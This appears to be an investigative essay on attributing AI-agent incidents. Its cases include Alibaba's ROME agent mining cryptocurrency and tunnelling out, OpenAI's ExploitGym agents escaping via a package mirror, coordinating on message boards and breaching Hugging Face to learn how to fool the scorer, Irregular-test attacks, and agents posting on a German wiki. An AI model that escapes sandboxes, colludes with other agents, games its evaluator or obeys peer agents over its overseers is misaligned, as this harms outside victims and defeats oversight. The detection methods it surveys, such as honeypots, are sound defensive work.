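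In *sfv's shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant argued for the poisoned package explanation. They said a reverse tunnel would be almost useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an outsider who wants to look around there and perhaps mine cryptocurrency.

This is the best argument against the published explanation, though it isn't decisive. Programmers often use tunnels to show others a half-finished website, and an agent may copy a common technique without needing it. The address at the other end of the tunnel would help identify the cause. A public tunnelling service would be compatible with an agent following a tutorial, whereas a server that security firms had already linked to criminals would point strongly to a package or an intruder. The account that was to receive the mined currency could help in the same way, but Alibaba's researchers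 published neither the address nor the account.

Other explanations survive the match in time as well, and each needs its own evidence:

| Explanation | Why it could match the alarm times | What could exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned package | Its code runs when the agent installs or uses it | Process lineage for each connection, and a check of the installed packages |
| Injected text | The agent reads the text and then acts on it | A review of everything the agent had read before its first suspicious command |
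| A person steering the agent | The instructions arrive as part of the task | The full prompts, and a list of who could change them |
| A person using the sandbox directly | The person is active while the agent is | Login records, and a check for commands that are missing from the trace |

The statement that the task prompts didn't request mining or tunnelling makes a plainly worded instruction from an engineer unlikely, but it doesn't cover files or web pages that the agent read during the task. Those deserved a check because Alibaba's team built its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, where strangers can publish text and software. The researchers knew about this danger, since after the incident they created training tasks with malicious files, vulnerable packages and misleading tool descriptions to teach the model to avoid them. They may well have checked the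 original episodes for the same things, but they don't report doing so.

It is also plausible that a person was responsible. According to a column from The Age, republished as QOSHE's *The curious case of the AI bot that went rogue* (2026), people have been investigated for cryptocurrency mining at a Texas school district and at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. A sandbox where an agent was running unpredictable code would have been a very good place for an Alibaba engineer to hide a mining program, though nothing published suggests that anyone did this. Tests can separate an agent acting alone from one under outside influence, but they need the original prompts and files.

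A configuration fault probably contributed, whoever was responsible. The training system was supposed to restrict each sandbox's network access, yet the traffic reached Alibaba Cloud's firewall. The rules either permitted the traffic, weren't in force, or were bypassed. *Let It Flow* also doesn't specify which of these happened.

### Missing details and a puzzling reply

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that outsiders trying to work out why an agent caused an incident would need logs of its activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. They also want developers to keep this material for investigators, because public databases of AI incidents usually leave out sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning. Alibaba's researchers describe their system in detail, but they don't quote any commands or reasoning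 text from the incident. They also don't give its date, the amount of computing time lost, or whether the firewall blocked the traffic or only reported it.

It isn't certain which model was responsible. The researchers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which suggests it was ROME, but they describe it in a section about collecting training data, which several models produced. If one of the others opened the tunnel, changing ROME's training would not have addressed the cause.

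The report first appeared in December 2025, but few people noticed the incident until March 2026, when Alexander Long, the head of an AI research firm, posted the passage on X. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) interprets the incident as the agent apparently deciding that more money and computing power would help with its tasks. Alibaba's researchers give no such motive. They call the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, without explaining what they mean by "instrumental". Alibaba and the lead author didn't immediately answer The Block's questions.

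Other accounts, including Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) and the OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), also rely on what the researchers wrote, so the number of reports adds nothing to the evidence. The OECD's entry is an AI-generated summary.

In March 2026, an X account called FutureLab2025 gave a different explanation. According to its post, the team had given a model the security task of investigating unusually high processor use on a server, and the model went beyond its instructions and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to "construct a suspicious process scenario". The account also said that monitoring caught this immediately and that everything happened inside a strictly isolated sandbox, with no effect outside it.

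The account may well belong to the team. Alibaba's *ROLL*, the public page for its training software, lists Taotian Future Living Lab as one of the developers, but that doesn't prove who wrote the post. If the post is genuine, the mining is much easier to understand, because a model investigating a suspicious process has an obvious reason to create one. A genuine post would also support the researchers' view that the agent carried out the mining directly.

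But the post is hard to reconcile with *Let It Flow*. *Let It Flow* reports that the behaviour went beyond the intended sandbox and diverted graphics processors from training, and that the researchers at first mistook it for an ordinary security incident. A simulated miner also doesn't explain a tunnel to an outside address. The post might describe only one of several episodes, or one of the two accounts might be wrong. The trace of the tunnelling episode and the process lineage of the connection could show whether the agent opened the tunnel itself. If it did, investigators would also need to see what it had read to learn why.

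## How OpenAI and Hugging Face traced one intrusion from two sides

Nobody has published records from the far end of Alibaba's tunnel. In July 2026, by contrast, Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated the same intrusion from both ends, though for a few days neither company knew it. Hugging Face was looking for whoever had broken into its servers, while OpenAI was investigating agents that had attacked its own research systems.

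The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve secret text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach the package mirror, which had one.

### What each company knew

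The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left each other notes in the mirror, then reached the internet through it | One team noticed an agent using the notes, and some forbidden internet access | No reported warning |
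| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the mirror and scanned the network | An alarm for port scanning, which responders traced to an ExploitGym evaluation that they left running | No reported warning |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the mirror until it failed | The mirror had an administrator-level compromise | No reported warning |
| 7–8 July | Started a new round of tests, regained internet access and set up a new message board | Nothing beyond the weaknesses it had just repaired | No reported warning |
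| 9–13 July | Prepared and carried out the break-in at Hugging Face | Nothing about the break-in | Signs of an intrusion over a weekend; staff cut off access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Went on attacking OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face had announced an attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data were safe | An AI agent had carried out the attack, but the model was unknown |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research cluster | An alarm about unusual account activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | No reported link to OpenAI |
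| 20 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut the evaluation down | Its agents had held Hugging Face credentials | It had already replaced two of those credentials, and had come across OpenAI's mirror in its own inquiry |

The message board began by accident, during training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the mirror and failed, but left a file there. Four days later another agent, which was missing a protein database file, left a note on purpose: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began answering them.

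Hugging Face knew nothing of this history. In its announcement of 16 July, it correctly said that an AI agent had carried out the intrusion. It said plainly that it didn't know which model was involved, but suggested either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open one without any. In both cases it described an attacker using the agents, and it did not consider that an agent might have acted without a human instigator. Its list of possibilities therefore left out the true one, as the FBI's list of CIA employees had. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls Hugging Face's account "the victim's view", to which OpenAI later added what only it could know.

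The agents' route also hid where they came from. They had taken over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and worked from it, so a network address in Hugging Face's logs could lead to that customer's application instead of to OpenAI. According to the technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the application while stopping the intrusion and matched them with records from its own servers. The company then knew in detail what the agents had done, but still could not identify their owner.

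### How the two investigations met

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the mirror. Responders connected the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw no sign of a link to Hugging Face. A file from an earlier run then led them to an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI's report calls "Organization 1". The agents had been keeping stolen credentials and attack tools in the account, which belonged to a user of the service whose credentials had leaked onto the public internet.

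The files that OpenAI preserved from this account included credentials for Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, describes this reply as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible. Hugging Face also reported that the hostname of OpenAI's mirror and the same outside storage account had appeared in its investigation.

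These three matches aren't equally strong evidence. The agents had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where any criminal could have found them too. If the two replaced credentials were among those 14, the match would prove little. If they were internal secrets from Hugging Face's servers, only an intruder was likely to have them. OpenAI doesn't specify which they were, and its report says this match made a common incident "possible".

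The storage account is better evidence. Its credentials had leaked too, so another thief could have used them, but two unrelated intruders are unlikely to have picked the same person's account in the same week. The hostname is probably the best evidence of the three. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so ordinary traffic from OpenAI would not have tied it to the intrusion, but an attacker unconnected to OpenAI would have had little reason to come across the name of an internal OpenAI server.

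Together, the matches show that the companies were investigating the same intrusion, but not that an agent was behind it. An employee of OpenAI, or an outsider who had broken into its research cluster, could have left the same hostname and used the same account.

### From one intrusion to the agents behind it

The agents' traces make it unlikely that a person was giving orders on the main message board under an agent's name. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 traces, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the board. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the traces for the action that had written each one. From this they estimate that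 the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

The original instructions are also evidence against a human instigator. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were each told to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, which is nearly the opposite of an order to attack Hugging Face. The exact wording is not public, though, and Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left the prompt out of its report.

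This review is limited because OpenAI chose the period it covered and supplied all the data. The agents had altered small parts of some traces, and the reviewers needed AI models to read most of the material. Still, anyone who blames a person would have to explain more than a thousand long records in which agents discuss the attack before and while carrying it out.

The two companies' timelines can also be checked against each other, and they mostly agree. For example, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the theft of administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters at 22:43 on 11 July, and OpenAI's report says an agent read the credential for that access shortly before midnight. The timelines differ on when the agent began running code at the base on Modal. In noze's summary, it was running commands there with full rights by 04:01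 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first code it ran there to 08:30. The companies may have kept different parts of the record, but neither has explained the gap. Their agreement on other points is not wholly independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline.

The attack came from many runs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

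Many of the 700 did have another agent as an instigator. One agent that had adopted the name PHASEONE[big] handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that originated with it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another case, in which an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had asked it to attack an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. An investigator who read only the second half of the first agent's trace might think that it had been following a person's orders.

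Runs also depended on what earlier runs had left behind. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left in the mirror and used it to create a new administrator credential. Matching the alarm to a run would identify which agents used the credential, but not where the key material came from.

### Where the warnings were lost

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Better detection would have helped only with the warnings it missed.

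Some events went unnoticed. Agents gained administrator rights on the mirror on the evening of 26 June, but responders discovered this only on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had crashed it. Agents were back on the internet from 8 July, and OpenAI reports no alarm about them until 19 July. OpenAI had AI monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It says its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used this incident to improve its monitoring. Still, the agents discussed the attack openly on the message board, which was on OpenAI's own server, and by the afternoon of 11 July the attack accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the board's traffic.

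On 27 June, OpenAI's responders correctly traced the port scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using the mirror both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop, and the agents kept their administrator rights for another week. OpenAI's report doesn't give the staff's reasons. They may have considered the alarm harmless once they had traced it to a hacking test, where port scanning is expected. However, the agents' task was to attack an assigned program, not the network around it, so identifying the evaluation did not settle whether their actions were allowed.

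Hugging Face had a similar problem with severity, although accounts of it differ. noze reports that several security tools raised signals during the attack but that nothing combined them. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* reports that the tools did combine them but failed to raise the alert's severity or page the on-call team. According to Hugging Face's first announcement, combining the signals revealed the compromise. All three accounts could be true if the signals were combined late or the combined alert stayed at a low priority. The attack peaked over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

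OpenAI also had information that didn't reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, and the responders on 27 June had seen the board too. But OpenAI writes that on 5 July the leaders in charge of the response weren't aware of the board or its significance. They dealt with a compromised server, and rebuilding the mirror happened to erase the messages.

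If leaders had known that agents were helping one another reach the internet, they might have asked whether the models would look for another way out. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. The first runs in Wijk and colleagues' data began at about 21:00 that day, and by 00:06 agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote in its blog post of the same day that they "should have". "Should have" seems right, at least for 27 June, when the responders already had most of the facts.

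A week passed between Hugging Face shutting the agents out on 13 July and the match on 20 July. Hugging Face's announcement contained no server names, addresses or account names that OpenAI could have searched for in its own logs. When OpenAI got in touch on 17 July (Willison says 16 July), it was asking whether its own data was safe. A victim may have good reasons not to publish such details during an investigation, but it could send them privately to the few companies that test hacking agents on this scale.

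There had been earlier clues to the link. On 10 July, Hugging Face's systems rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. That would have been weak evidence by itself, because many AI developers use the site for ordinary work. In May, agents on an unrelated OpenAI task had used leaked Hugging Face credentials to create a repository and small relay programs there, although OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July attack. The message board offered the best chance of finding the link sooner. If someone at OpenAI had searched it for mentions of Hugging Face on 17 July, the two companies would probably have connected their investigations three days earlier.

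The alert on 19 July was a good one, but responders didn't begin to stop the runs until more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

### Why so many agents went looking

OpenAI's explanation begins with tasks that the agents couldn't do. No model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If we divide each group's share of the discussed tasks by the size of the group, the ratio is

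(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved.

This is by far the best evidence so far for treating an impossible task as the counterpart of a human stressor, but it doesn't come from an experiment. An agent that can't solve its task keeps working after others have finished, so it has more time to find the board. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part. The board may also have magnified the difference, because agents with the same task formed teams and discussed that task more. To control for the extra time, an experiment comparing solvable and unsolvable tasks would have to stop both groups of agents after the same amount of work.

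The tasks that no model had solved are also not quite the same as the impossible ones. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, which is more than the 22 per cent that no model had solved. Both figures could be correct if models got some of the flags by an unintended route.

An unsolvable task wasn't enough to produce the attack. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly among them, about 4,400 would have received an unsolved task. Fewer than a third as many agents ever used the board.

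Training probably accounts for part of the rest. The research model that drove the attack had been trained while the earlier message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI reviewed one of the runs used to train the model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. Training had also rewarded misconduct in some cases. In one broken task, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the page offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and earned a positive reward. Nobody has published a comparison with a model trained without such cases, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

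The agents' purpose turned out to be stranger than either company first thought. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had wanted to obtain the test's solutions from Hugging Face, and Hugging Face came to the same view. This was a natural inference, because the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test.

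The traces show that within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how the agents obtained their flags, so they could have passed by simply submitting them.

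The correction matters to investigators because the stolen files alone would have kept supporting the first theory. It also changes what investigators look for, since agents that only wanted the answers would have had no motive to continue once they had them, and these agents kept going for days.

### Broken isolation or misaligned models

Several security writers regard the incident mainly as a failure of ordinary controls. noze argues that the attack on Hugging Face became serious because of three common misconfigurations, including a shared account with far more rights than it needed. trackr.live similarly describes an agent that advanced mostly by using valid credentials and overly broad permissions once it was inside.

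The same argument applies to OpenAI, perhaps more strongly. It ran a test that asked models to hack, turned off safeguards that might have stopped them, and connected their sandboxes to a shared server with internet access. OpenAI can reply that the agents exploited flaws in the mirror that nobody had known about. That defence is fair for May but weaker for July, because by then agents had already used the mirror to reach the internet, and OpenAI gave them a repaired copy of the same service. On this view, a sandbox for hacking tests should contain whatever the model tries, so the argument doesn't depend on what the models wanted.

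Schneier asks why OpenAI isn't facing charges under American computer crime law. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an early program that spread across the internet after its author released it, and calls the worm "an experiment that escaped the lab". His question is about Lin's last kind of attribution, to the party ultimately responsible, and it remains open even though no human instigated the intrusion. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena.

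Others think the focus on isolation leaves out the most important part. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that a fiancé works at Anthropic, complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the attack's implications. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a demand to know how the agent had rationalised its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues answer that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

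Some of the remaining agents read the same messages, had the same opportunity and refused. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't." The barrier was missing for all the agents, so its absence can't explain why some refused and others didn't; the difference was in how the model responded.

OpenAI's later experiments support this. OpenAI tested how readily a model would compromise computer systems during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software used for OpenAI's public products.

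*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, raises the concern that OpenAI confuses suppressing the symptoms of misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions) with reducing the misalignment itself. A model that behaves well only under certain instructions may still have the tendency it learned in training. The essay also points out that probing and unauthorised communication had been increasing during training, and that this "was not that hidden".

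The security writers are right that the quickest way to prevent this attack would have been to give the mirror no route to the internet. The agents could then hardly have reached Hugging Face, whatever their tendencies. But they treat the models' behaviour as a given, and the refusals and the later experiments both suggest that it was not. Their account also doesn't explain the damage inside OpenAI, where the agents attacked systems that they could reach without going online.

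Outsiders will find it hard to establish how far the research model's training was to blame. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model, and Wijk and colleagues could not run it even during their visits, so they had to infer its tendencies from what it had already done.

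## Telling a human operator from an AI agent, and one's own agent from someone else's

Hugging Face worked out within days that an AI agent had broken into its servers, but not whose agent it was. The two questions need different evidence. To judge whether an intruder is a person or an agent, an investigator can look at how it works, waits and fails. This behaviour reveals little about who launched the agent, because outside attackers use agents too.

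### Pace, working hours and parallel activity

Hugging Face's technical timeline, as quoted by Schneier, reconstructs about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The daily totals from noze give the average time between actions:

| Day | Actions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 21 seconds |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 76 seconds |
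| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 11 seconds |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 22 seconds |
| Monday 13 July (until 14:14) | 1,130 | 45 seconds |

These averages are closer to human speed than the total suggests. An experienced administrator can type a short command every 11 seconds, though not for 24 hours. A few people working in shifts, or one person with a script, could match Saturday's total. The averages also don't show any bursts or pauses, and cover only the actions that Hugging Face recovered.

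Working hours are no clearer as evidence. A gap at the same time every night suggests a human operator, since an agent doesn't need to sleep. The attack's two busiest days fell on a weekend, which is consistent with an agent that ignores the calendar, but human intruders also like weekends because fewer defenders are at work. The daily total varied nearly sevenfold although no person was directing the attack, so an uneven pace isn't evidence of a human schedule.

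Bollinger and colleagues list continuous activity at a non-human pace among 12 observable traces of AI systems outside human control, but rate its value for detection as low because it is "easily mimicked". A long stretch of work by a single operator is somewhat better evidence. In four incidents that Anthropic has assessed, each run was a single Claude agent working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Few people could keep going for 34 hours, though a simple script can run for months.

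Activity in many places at once is also evidence against one person at a keyboard. Hugging Face saw its intruder working from many short-lived sandboxes. However, a criminal can rent a hundred machines and run the same program on all of them. Parallel activity is stronger evidence of an AI agent if each machine tries something different and then uses what the others have found. A script can't easily do that, although a team of people can. The absence of parallel activity is only weak evidence of a human operator, since the agents in Anthropic's incidents all worked alone.

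### Pauses, failures and invented details

The pause between receiving a result and sending the next command can help separate scripts, agents and people. A fixed script may continue within milliseconds, whatever the result was, while a person has to read the result first. An agent has to generate text, so its pause depends on how much it writes. If a model produces 50 tokens (pieces of words) a second, a 100-token command takes two seconds, but the same command after 3,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a minute. The victim sees only the command, so a one-minute pause could come from either an agent or a person.

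Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. A high number of failures is weak evidence of an agent by itself, because a script that guesses passwords also fails almost every time. The intruder's response to each failure is better evidence. A script repeats itself or moves to the next item on its list, whereas an agent can read the error message and try another approach. Skilled people do this too, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, relays Hugging Face's point that a human could have found and used the same weaknesses. But few people could change their approach after thousands of failures in less than five days.

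Forlini also quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent had made every destructive request to the cloud service as a simulation. Not all agents are this cautious. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to a real company.

Invented details are a more distinctive sign, because language models sometimes make things up. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which the attackers used Claude, and said the model sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. An intruder who tries an account that has never existed may therefore be an agent. But old lists of stolen passwords also contain many accounts that no longer exist, and a person following a chatbot's advice may repeat details it invented.

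Explanatory comments have the same weakness. Language models often add comments to the code they write, even when nobody will read them. Since many programmers now use such models, a neatly commented script may show that a model wrote it, but not whether a person or an agent ran it.

### Honeypots for AI attackers

Investigators can set up a honeypot instead of waiting for an intruder to reveal itself. A honeypot is a machine that looks vulnerable but exists only to attract and record attackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, put on the public internet to look for AI agents among the attackers.

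The design combines two tests. The first uses prompt injection for defence. The server plants instructions in the output it shows the attacker, and an ordinary script ignores them because it can't understand them. The second is timing, since a person could follow the same instructions but would usually take longer. A quick and correct response is therefore better evidence of an agent than either speed or understanding alone.

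In a trial lasting a few weeks, the honeypot recorded 800,000 hacking attempts and six potential AI agents, or about one in 133,000 attempts. All six could be false positives, since a test that wrongly flagged just one attempt in 100,000 would flag eight. The test could also miss real agents, because a model that has learned to ignore injected instructions would look like a script or a person. The trial is from 2024, so it can't show how common AI attackers are now. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's public page, has since reported more than 16.6 million interactions.

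*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) proposes a broader set of defences that exploit the weaknesses of language models. These could help with attribution, since an intruder caught by a trap that works only on language models is probably using one. In a training cluster, though, the company's own agents could fall into the same trap. To tell them from an outsider's agent, the team needs bait that only one run can see, much as only a few people knew about Rippling's decoy channel. For example, it could put a different dummy password in each sandbox. If somebody uses the password from sandbox 88, the likely source is the run in that sandbox or someone who had access to it. Even this may fail if agents leave each other notes, as OpenAI's did, because one run may find the password and another may use it.

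### Agents that work for outsiders

The 2025 espionage campaign shows that an intrusion can involve both a human operator and an AI agent, so it can be a mistake to choose between them. Anthropic judged that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each operation. Claude was the immediate actor for most of the intrusion, and the group was the instigator. A victim who correctly recognised an agent from its speed could still have missed the people directing it.

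In principle, long pauses followed by a change of direction might be a sign of those people. But an agent may also pause because its model is overloaded or because it is waiting for another agent.

An outsider's agent can also look like one that a laboratory is testing. The group had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. If Claude had written "authorised test" in a script, an investigator might have mistaken the agent for one that had escaped from an AI company.

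Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes a more recent intrusion, on 10 May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The security firm Sysdig called everything after the initial break-in "AI-agent-led". The intruder copied a database in under an hour, using 11 internet addresses. So Hugging Face had good reason to suspect an outside attacker with an agent, even though this turned out to be wrong.

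### Clues to an agent's owner

A company that runs its own agents needs evidence of where an agent came from as well as how it behaved. Several kinds of clue can point to an internal run:

| Clue | Why it points inward | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | The traffic came from one of the company's sandboxes | An intruder may be using the same server, or an agent may have sent its traffic through somebody else's machine |
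| Name of an evaluation task | Outsiders seldom know the internal names | Names leak, and anyone can copy them |
| Something from the test environment, such as the name of a made-up company | It has no meaning outside the test | Several companies may use the same test |
| Access that only an internal run had | Nobody else should hold that run's credential | Another run, an engineer or an intruder may have copied it |
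| A target that helps with a test but earns no money | A criminal would have little reason to choose it | The target may be valuable after all, or the intruder may be imitating an agent |

The credential is usually the strongest of these clues, especially if it expires when the run ends and its use matches a command in the trace. The value of a source address depends on records of who was using it. The attack on Hugging Face came through a Modal customer's application, and the hostname of OpenAI's mirror was a better clue than the source address.

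An intruder's tools are a poor clue to who is behind an attack. In its first announcement, Hugging Face wrote that the intruder's software appeared to be based on a framework for security research. This was perceptive, since OpenAI was running a hacking test, but criminals can use such frameworks too, so the observation couldn't distinguish an AI company's test from a criminal's attack.

### What Irregular's victims could see

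The incidents at Irregular, the firm whose setup error gave Anthropic's models internet access, show that a victim may have little evidence of what happened. Anthropic identified the first three on 24 July 2026 by searching its own traces, although the earliest dated from April. It managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

If the victims had noticed the attacks, they would probably have suspected ordinary crime. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of real data. In another, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one of them by well-known methods. Bollinger and colleagues rate a mismatch between capability and goal, such as great sophistication applied to something trivial, as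 a valuable sign of an AI system. That sign would not have helped the victims in either incident, because the methods were basic and they couldn't see that the goal was to win an exercise.

The third incident left a better clue, but the victims couldn't use it. Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions for a made-up company that mentioned a package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public index of Python software. In the hour or so that the package was available, 15 real systems installed it, including a security company's scanner, from which Claude obtained credentials. The company could have seen a malicious package that stole passwords, which is a familiar crime. The package's name could have led an investigator to the exercise, but only someone who already knew about the exercise would have recognised the name.

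Recognising the exercise would still not have shown which model was responsible. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each disclosed that a model reached the internet during Irregular's tests and attacked outside systems. A victim who traced an intrusion to Irregular would therefore have had at least three developers to ask. Irregular's account doesn't give the total number of incidents, so it is little help to an organisation with an unexplained break-in.

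When a developer says it searched its traces and found nothing, the strength of that evidence also depends on which traces it searched. Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in that set. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage of the search, and found no others of similar severity.

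### What outsiders learned from a German wiki

The German wiki incident left far more public evidence. DseWiki was a largely dormant site for programmers that anyone could edit. From May 2026, AI agents used it to exchange answers to timed tasks that involved looking up information on the web. A moderator noticed the edits on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Spam was a sensible guess when strangers were posting lists of links on a neglected site. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 more edits.

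Researchers found the activity only in late August, while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. They had asked a language model which kinds of website would accept edits through requests normally used only to read pages, and its suggestions included early wikis. Their report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki), describes about 18,000 posts.

Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* describes how researchers attributed the edits on a wiki to OpenAI's agents. The speed of the edits and their focus on test-like questions suggested agents in training or testing, but these could have belonged to any developer. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26". However, anyone can choose such a name, and the agents also impersonated the wiki's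 moderators. Models from other developers have sometimes called themselves ChatGPT, so an agent could misidentify its developer even without any intent to deceive.

Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other organisations. The agents also used addresses from Amazon, DigitalOcean and Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

The best evidence was a record of visits to the site by people connected with OpenAI, since few companies would have reason to inspect a dormant German wiki. Reports differ on when these visits took place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that the activity stopped abruptly after them, which would suggest that OpenAI had found its agents and shut them down. Seetharaman and Satter describe repeated visits after the episode, which would show that the company was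 interested but not that it stopped the activity. Both could be true, because activity fell to zero on 22 June and then resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

Together, these clues made a good case that the agents were OpenAI's, though none was enough alone. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), this was still partly an educated guess until OpenAI confirmed it. The researchers had the agents' posts but not their reasoning, so they couldn't be sure exactly what the agents had done. They concluded that these were probably not the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI also described the two incidents as unrelated. Identifying the company therefore didn't show that the incidents had the same cause.

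Other sites have had less evidence to work with. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who searched for the odd names and repeated phrases that the agents had used. They found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites but haven't traced most of the new sites to any company.

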